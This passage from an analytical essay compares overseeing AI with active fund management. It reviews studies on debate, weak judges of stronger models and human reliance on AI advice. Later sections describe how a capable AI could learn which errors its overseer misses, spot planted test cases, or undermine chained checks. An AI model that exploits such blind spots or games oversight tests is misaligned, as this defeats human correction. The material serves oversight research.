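Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people did several tasks with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was more accurate than either the people or the AI working separately.

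If people's errors were independent of the AI's, exactly one of the two would be right in about 48 per cent of the hotel cases, and the AI would be right in 69 per cent of those. To improve on the AI, people would have to pick the right answer in more than 69 per cent of those cases. Their final score implies that they picked it in about 60 per cent. The same calculation for the bird cases implies that they picked it in 86 per cent.

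Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. If so, people are least able to judge advice on the tasks where they need it most. One exception is *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people who questioned an unreliable language model through chat did much better than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided.

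*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI output. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

This fits the forecasting formula, since people tend to repeat the AI's mistakes when they read its verdict first but can form their own view when they read the evidence. Jain and colleagues also found that combining separate human and AI ratings, guided by the AI's confidence, worked better than relying on either alone.

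The effect of explanations is harder to interpret. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, while in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could mean people understood the advice better. But anything that makes people follow a stronger AI more often will raise their scores, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes.

#### When doctors stop objecting

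*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

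The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, which could have led them to look less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is only a rough measure of whether radiologists caught the AI's errors. As with the bail judges, the rate of agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

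#### Forecasts

Forecasting resembles fund management more closely than reading scans does, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study didn't isolate the reason for the improvement. It measured the improvement over people working alone, which is an easier comparison than with the AI alone.

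Another approach is to change the AI so that people have more to add. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers instructing a model to make forecasts whose errors tend to be in the opposite direction to people's. In the earlier sales example, the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and the best combination cut the squared error by 4 per cent. With a correlation of −0.3, the cut would be 41 per cent. But the instruction might make the model's forecasts worse, which would cancel some of the gain.

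### Judging a debate between stronger models

People overseeing an AI often have to judge its arguments as well as its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but people gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

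In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, usually imagined as a person, picks one. If one system makes a false claim, the other can point it out. The judge then only has to recognise the better argument, which may be easier than working out the answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debating models could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, some judges heard from a single model, called a consultant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, whether right or wrong.

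| Help available to the judge | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to answer at least 89 per cent of the questions correctly, and people who judged a debate did nearly as well. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In one version of the debate, they were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

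The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. The model judges became more accurate when more persuasive models debated, and less accurate when a more persuasive consultant argued alone. This suggests that an overseer who hears only one side may do worse as AI improves.

The judges in these experiments had an unusual advantage, because software marked each quotation that really appeared in the story and the judges knew to trust only those. They were also as capable as the debaters and lacked only the text. An overseer of a more capable AI, by contrast, may have all the relevant facts and still not understand them.

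#### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a single consultant on every task. Debate also beat answering without help when the debaters could see a source text that the judge couldn't. When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering directly, and the weakest judge did better alone.

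Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges who heard only that model were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against it, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected a few more of its right ones.

However, language models may be poor substitutes for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of each group to start with a false belief. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, with no hidden text.

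Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy stayed about the same, going from 51 to 49 per cent. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

These gains are real but small. The percentages for single judges imply a group of 92 people, so a final score of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues chose as weaker judges answered 85 to 93 per cent of the same kind of question correctly before seeing any debate. People would have scored far higher by accepting one of those models' answers, although this would not help if the model were wrong or dishonest.

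Debate helped model judges less than human judges. It raised the accuracy of one commercial model, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 per cent, and made no clear difference to the other commercial models. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Experiments that use weak models as judges may therefore understate what people gain from debate.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

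Debate depends on the judge's ability to recognise a good answer she couldn't have produced. Software and logic puzzles are useful for testing this ability because a computer can check for certain whether a solution works.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as a critic, deciding whether the solution was right and arguing for that view. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. One of those judges could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 per cent.

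The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge checks the critic's claims. They couldn't show that either condition matters on its own, because there were only five pairings and both problems appeared in the same two. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

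That last result may depend on how strong the judge is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train a model, with another model as judge. An extra turn of debate made no difference with a normal judge, but it made judgements more reliable when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fifty words.

A checker also needs to make different mistakes from the system it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared how well models check one another's answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. This matches the earlier calculation, in which independent errors made up for lower accuracy. On trivia questions the stronger model was better, presumably because a checker that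 lacks the relevant fact can't detect the error.

Checking an AI system is harder when it carries out a long task than when it answers a question. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people who reviewed the logs of an AI that operates a computer. The logs listed every step and included summaries, yet people missed small errors that had large effects.

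#### Research that experts rejected

Experts did much better in a study of AI-run research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce its own paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed as if for a leading conference.

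Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on promising ideas after small tests and drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. One reviewer wrote that the agent tried a few signals that failed and then concluded that no such signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

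The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict, and they published most of the material so that others can judge.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws as the human experts. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their claims, and treated fatal problems as no more urgent than minor ones. The AI seemed better at criticising research than at doing it, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how accurate its reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

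The argument about overseers of a stronger predictor doesn't apply to the two experts, because they were better than the AI at this task, as were the people who identified birds. Each expert had spent months on the question, and a thorough review took days. Few overseers will have that much knowledge or time, and the experts' advantage may shrink as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

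### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. They trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

The same method worked unchanged against other superhuman programs. Human experts could also learn it and use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. The researchers found that the underlying weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, though later programs may no longer have it.

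A predictor can have a much better average without being efficient relative to weaker observers, and KataGo is an example. It would beat these experts in almost any ordinary game, but in one kind of position they can predict that it will go wrong, and how. Its record against people wouldn't reveal this, because these positions rarely come up unless an opponent aims for them.

A program found KataGo's weakness by playing against it solely to win, and people could then understand what the program had done. They had not found the weakness by watching KataGo play. An overseer who reviewed only KataGo's ordinary games, relying on her own sense of a good move, would have approved the blunders or objected to sound moves. She would have had a much better chance of catching the blunders if someone had first searched for KataGo's weaknesses and taught her the pattern to look for.

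## How overseeing an AI differs from managing a fund

Steps 5 and 6 apply the fund managers' failure to AI. Step 5 is the claim that an AI system that predicts better than people is at least as hard to improve on as a share price, and step 6 is the conclusion that expert overseers can't correct it. But an overseer's job differs from a fund manager's in several ways, some of which make it easier and some harder.

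### Prices do not choose actions

Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing the American stock market as a system that takes in billions of data points, works by opaque means, lacks common sense and may prove impossible to control. The author credits the comparison between markets and AI to a small but influential group of social and cognitive scientists, and writes that we allow the market to make major decisions.

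Yudkowsky uses the market as an example of good prediction, but he doesn't think the comparison extends to decisions. In the Arbital entry on efficiency, he points out that market prices don't choose among possible actions. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to get a well-traded market to design a nuclear reactor so good that anyone claiming to have a better design would almost certainly be wrong. Prices influence decisions, since a company with a high share price can raise money more cheaply, but people at the company still decide what to build.

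Yudkowsky thinks a chess program is a closer comparison. An ordinary player who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. When he wrote this, he thought a grandmaster with hours to study the position might still find a better move. Chess programs have improved since then, so even grandmasters probably have less to add now.

Companies also choose actions, and outsiders can often see their mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that a company's share price commonly jumps when it fires a chief executive or drops a policy that many traders already knew was bad. The mistake lasted for years because those traders could not profit by correcting it, though the company's directors could have ended it at any time. An overseer who can block an AI's proposals has similar power to the directors, and may use it well even if she could never predict the share price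 better than the market.

Chess programs and companies suggest opposite answers to step 5. A system that chooses actions can be far better than its critics, or it can make errors that many of them see. We can't tell from the fund managers' record whether an AI system will be more like a chess program or a company, so step 5 needs evidence about AI.

### Whether an AI must be better at everything

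The commenter objected to the Arbital entry because AI systems are usually smarter than people only in some ways. They also argue that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. They see no sudden change in the safety problem, or in an AI's economic value, when it becomes smarter in every way, and they think that assuming an AI is better at everything makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, they are willing to assume only that the AI is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

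The comments are unsigned, but the reply is probably Yudkowsky's, since it defends the entry's purpose. Its writer concedes that efficiency is a very powerful property and often a stronger assumption than a conclusion needs. He keeps the concept because an AI with enough cognitive power would plausibly have the property, and because market prices and game-playing programs are existing examples. The concept is also a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will pursue a goal by some foolish method when they can think of a better one themselves. He adds that an AI that is efficient in no domain isn't relevant to the discussion, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

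The commenter and the reply can both be right, because the commenter is discussing when AI becomes dangerous and the reply describes what a very advanced AI would be like. The commenter does allow that being smarter in every way is a fundamental threshold for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful", which is the measure an overseer cares about. She may therefore face a dangerous system long before she faces one she can't correct. Until then step 6 is false, and an organisation that believed it would dismiss its reviewers while they could still help.

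### Competition and the value of a correction

Fund managers compete with one another, and their trading helps set the price each is trying to beat. Once one manager has spotted a mispricing and traded on it, the next to spot it gains little.

Overseers don't use up one another's discoveries in this way. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI system to recommend drug doses, and a pharmacist at each hospital notices that it ignores kidney disease. All ten protect their patients, the tenth as much as the first. Training all ten pharmacists better would help every hospital, but training every active investor better would not change their average return, because by Sharpe's arithmetic their gains come from one another.

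One of the strongest objections to the argument is that competition explains much of fund managers' poor record, and someone overseeing an AI doesn't face it. A pharmacist who notices that an AI system is recommending overdoses can keep preventing them for as long as the fault lasts.

An overseer's corrections can still make her look less useful over time if the developers learn from them. In the earlier example, the engineer caught 6 of the 10 ruinous changes among the AI's 1,000 proposals. Suppose the developers retrain the system to replace the 6 she caught with good proposals, but it still makes the 4 she missed. If she misses those 4 again and still blocks a tenth of the good proposals, the company gains about 480 units with her reviews and 980 without them. Her record now looks like a poor fund manager's, even though the system improved because of her earlier catches.

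### Noticing a few bad proposals

An AI overseer and a fund manager differ more in what they stand to gain or lose from a single decision than in how well they have to forecast. The overseer doesn't have to forecast better than the AI in general, and the manager can likewise hold the index and depart from it only when she feels sure.

The engineer came out ahead even though most of the proposals she blocked were good, because a bad change cost 200 times as much as a good one earned. A fund manager will rarely find a bet like that on the market. If a share offered a small, known loss and a fair chance of a gain 200 times as large, other traders would bid up its price until the odds were ordinary. An AI's proposed changes to a company's software don't go through a market, so nothing removes the lopsided cases before the engineer sees them.

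One commenter on the Arbital entry guesses that when Google Maps seems to suggest a stupid route, the route really is stupid about 40 per cent of the time. For an ordinary player watching a strong chess program, the figure would be close to zero. Only 5.7 per cent of the engineer's refusals were correct, but that was more than enough to make refusing worthwhile. An overseer can therefore be useful even when most of her objections are wrong, provided the errors she catches are serious enough.

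*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, not by forecasting accuracy. Oversight can work only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can detect them, and she has an effective way to intervene. The traders who saw that Palm was overpriced in early 2000 met the first two conditions, but they couldn't borrow enough shares to bet against it. An overseer with a veto usually meets all three.

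A veto works only if it comes in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, especially when many of them interact. An emergency stop, or a tool that reverses an agent's actions, may not help once the agent has done something irreversible. A company could make its agents wait for approval before such actions, but they would then lose some of the autonomy that made them worth using.

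*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) raises a more basic objection: supporters of human oversight must show that adding a person leads to a better outcome, not only that AI is unreliable. The paper mentions "asymmetrical forgiveness", people's tendency to react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a person's. If the engineer became suspicious after one bad change and blocked 198 good proposals instead of 99, while still catching 6 bad ones, the company would lose 40 units and would do slightly better to stop using the AI.

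The objection is correct as a demand for evidence, but the opposite view needs evidence too. Someone who wants to remove the engineer has to show that the company would do better without her.

### Reasons and evidence

A share price is a single number with no explanation attached. A fund manager can question a company's executives and study its accounts, but she can't ask for the reasoning behind a price she disagrees with.

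An overseer can ask an AI system for its reasons. Suppose the system proposes deleting a database on the grounds that nobody uses it. An engineer can check the access records herself and find that the payroll department opens the database every December. She doesn't need to be better than the AI at managing databases to see that the proposal is a mistake.

This advantage is moderate because an explanation helps the engineer only if she can check it, as the debate and fact-checking experiments suggested. Access records are useful because they exist independently of the AI's argument. If the AI also wrote the records, or chose which months to show, she would be little better off than a trader looking at a price.

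### Knowing what people want

Some objections to an AI's proposal don't depend on a forecast, so a more accurate AI would not weaken them. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that an operation would raise a patient's chance of living five more years from 60 to 70 per cent. Her doctor may agree with both figures and still advise against the operation, because the patient has said she would rather spend the next few months at home.

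*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists three roles in which people would keep an advantage over very capable AI, though it describes all three as precarious. One is "intent arbitration", which means settling conflicts between values that a system's programmed goal doesn't capture. The others are checking and taking responsibility for AI's work, and handling situations so unfamiliar that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

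A fund manager may know that her clients dislike risk or refuse to own tobacco companies, and she can choose their shares accordingly, but this doesn't help her predict prices. An AI's overseer can use knowledge of what people want to correct the AI even if it plans perfectly, since it may have the wrong goal.

The overseer's knowledge can be decisive when people disagree about the aim, as in the medical example, but it adds little when everyone wants the same thing, such as software that doesn't crash. An AI may also learn to predict what people want, perhaps better than their doctors can. The patient would still be entitled to decide for herself and to change her mind, so somebody would need to ask her.

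### An AI with aims of its own

Traders sometimes spread false rumours to move a price, but the price itself has no goals and isn't trying to mislead anyone. Savers who can't beat the market can therefore buy an index fund and earn about what the market earns. An AI can pursue goals, so accepting everything it proposes is safe only if those goals match what its users want.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible while people want to flourish. He said the future would be some compromise between the two, which might be mostly paperclips if AI systems were much more competent than people. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why this would be so much worse than having a very bad employee. Christiano replied that the comparison was "not that bad", and thought he might differ from some other alignment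 researchers on this.

An employer can usually deal with a bad employee because other people understand the work about as well as the employee does. An AI that understands the work better than its overseer could also learn what she tends to miss. Suppose the engineer catches 90 per cent of one kind of bad software change and 30 per cent of another. If the two kinds are equally common, she catches 60 per cent on average, and the company gains 455 units. If all 10 bad changes are of the second kind, she catches 3 on average, and the company loses about 2,545 units.

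If an AI's developers train it on its overseer's approvals, the training will reinforce whatever she lets through, including bad changes she can't recognise. Her errors would then become more correlated with the AI's as a result of the oversight itself, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive her. A fund manager's mistakes have no such effect on the price, because other traders profit by correcting them.

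If Anyone Builds It warns about plans to outwit a very advanced AI. It criticises films in which a brilliant villain follows a plan with a flaw the whole audience can see, because an intelligent villain would see it too. Similarly, if a simple trick for exposing a deceptive AI is obvious to an overseer, a system much more capable than she is could probably anticipate it.

The economist Robin Hanson doesn't think that people outmatched by their agents will necessarily be harmed by them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he imagines a twelve-year-old who hires agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspects the child would be better off with more capable agents. Economists' models of delegation usually assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically show only modest losses from delegating. Hanson thinks anyone who expects much worse from AI has to explain what is special about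 it.

Hanson's comparison with a child ruler is a better guide to an AI with aims than the stock market is, because the ruler's agents have interests that differ from the child's. But those agents face courts, rivals and other adults who can understand what they did, and people dispute whether AI systems would face anything equivalent. Hanson's optimism would have some basis if AI agents could check one another honestly, but a second agent would add little if it shared the first one's aims or blind spots.

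An AI might aim to get past its overseer, and this is the most serious reason that overseeing one is harder than managing a fund. How much it matters depends on how likely such aims are. The fund record can't help with that question because share prices don't have aims.

### Learning from mistakes

A fund manager sees her results every trading day, while someone overseeing an AI may learn about an error years later or never. If the overseer blocks a good proposal, nobody finds out how it would have turned out. Bail judges likewise never learn what the defendants they detain would have done if released.

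Daily returns give a fund manager less of an advantage over someone overseeing an AI than they seem to, because they are mostly noise. Even a skilled manager may need decades of returns to prove her skill. An engineer who learns within a week that an approved change has crashed the system gets a much clearer lesson from that one case.

Rare disasters are harder to learn from. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who sells options, which are contracts that let the buyer trade at a fixed price later. The seller collects a small payment each time and occasionally suffers an enormous loss, so a long run of profits is weak evidence that the strategy is sound. An AI agent's good record can mislead in the same way. If each action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 actions without one, and still about a 5 per cent chance of completing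 3,000.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing their outputs doesn't reliably catch. Testing an agent beforehand can't cover everything either, because its developers design it to handle situations they haven't listed. The paper concludes that people need to assess an agent's actions as it takes them. This is more demanding than managing a fund, where the manager can wait for the closing price.

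Organisations can make up for some of the missing feedback by planting known errors among the real proposals. An engineer who approves one can find out the same afternoon. No one can test a fund manager this way, because nobody can create a share whose true value is known in advance. The method works less well against errors nobody has imagined, and an AI that recognised the test cases might behave differently in real ones.

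### How far ahead the predictor is

Market prices get their information from traders, most of whom have been people or have used models that people built. A price may combine more information than any one manager has, but somebody knew each part of it. An AI system could find patterns that no person has noticed and that it could not easily explain. An AI's advantage over its overseer may therefore become much larger than a price's advantage over a good analyst.

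The analyst also has some protection because, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, a market must leave some errors for well-informed people to find. There is no such guarantee that people can find an AI's errors. Its developers can pay for its training whether or not human critics still find anything wrong, so its errors could become undetectable to everyone who checks it.

Yudkowsky's definition helps to place a system on this scale because efficiency is always relative to someone. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose mistakes most players can't foresee but the program Stockfish can. An overseer outmatched by one AI might likewise get help from another of similar strength, as in the debate experiments, but she would then have to know whether to trust the helper.

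*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to measure how oversight changes as the stronger system's lead grows, including in a chain where each trusted system checks a more capable successor. The first limitation it lists is the simplicity of its settings. It simulates oversight in a single step and treats the links as independent, while in practice an error at one link may make errors at the next more or less likely. If three independent checks each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 73 per cent of the time. But if a system that got past the first check then helped to run the second, the later checks might be worthless.

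The size of the gap is a weak argument against today's overseers, who can still find faults in AI-run research, and it varies greatly from task to task. It will matter more as systems improve. Unlike the competition that fund managers face, the gap could eventually make step 6 true even for overseers with plenty of time and no rivals.

### Who does the reviewing

Fund managers are heavily selected, highly paid, and supported by analysts. Many people who review AI output have none of these advantages. If fund managers can't beat their predictor, less able and less motivated reviewers might seem even less likely to improve on theirs.

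Selection works less well for fund managers than their pay suggests, since pension plans that interviewed them at length still picked managers who did no better than the alternatives. It may work better for AI overseers, because an employer can test candidates on proposals whose faults are already known. An organisation can also change what it pays them. Overseers' disadvantage in selection and pay is therefore moderate, and it reflects current staffing more than what people are able to do.

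Limited time is a harder problem to solve. A fund manager decides how many trades to consider, but a reviewer's workload depends on how much the AI produces. Reading 1,000 proposals at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Reviewing them carefully at 20 minutes each would take more than eight working weeks, and the AI could produce thousands more in that time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the limit on how much AI can safely do, because the supply of capable reviewers grows slowly and may even shrink. People generally learn to judge work by first doing it themselves, so if AI takes over beginners' jobs, fewer people will gain the experience to oversee it. The paper suggests using AI-generated practice to rebuild that experience. Fund management faces a milder version of the problem, since index funds reduce the demand for analysts, but those who remain can still be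 rewarded for their work.

| Difference | Overseer's task | Strength of the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers compete away what they know, but overseers don't | Easier | Strong |
| Catching one disaster can pay for many needless refusals | Easier | Strong if refusing is safe and the veto comes in time |
| An AI can supply reasons and evidence | Easier | Moderate, since she must be able to check them |
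| She may know what people want | Easier | Strong where aims conflict, weak where everyone agrees |
| An AI may have aims of its own | Harder | Potentially decisive, but its likelihood is disputed |
| She may learn of errors late or never | Harder | Moderate, because planted errors can help |
| An AI may be much further ahead than a price | Harder | Weak in many tasks today, stronger as AI improves |
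| Reviewers have less selection, pay and time | Harder | Moderate, with time the hardest to fix |
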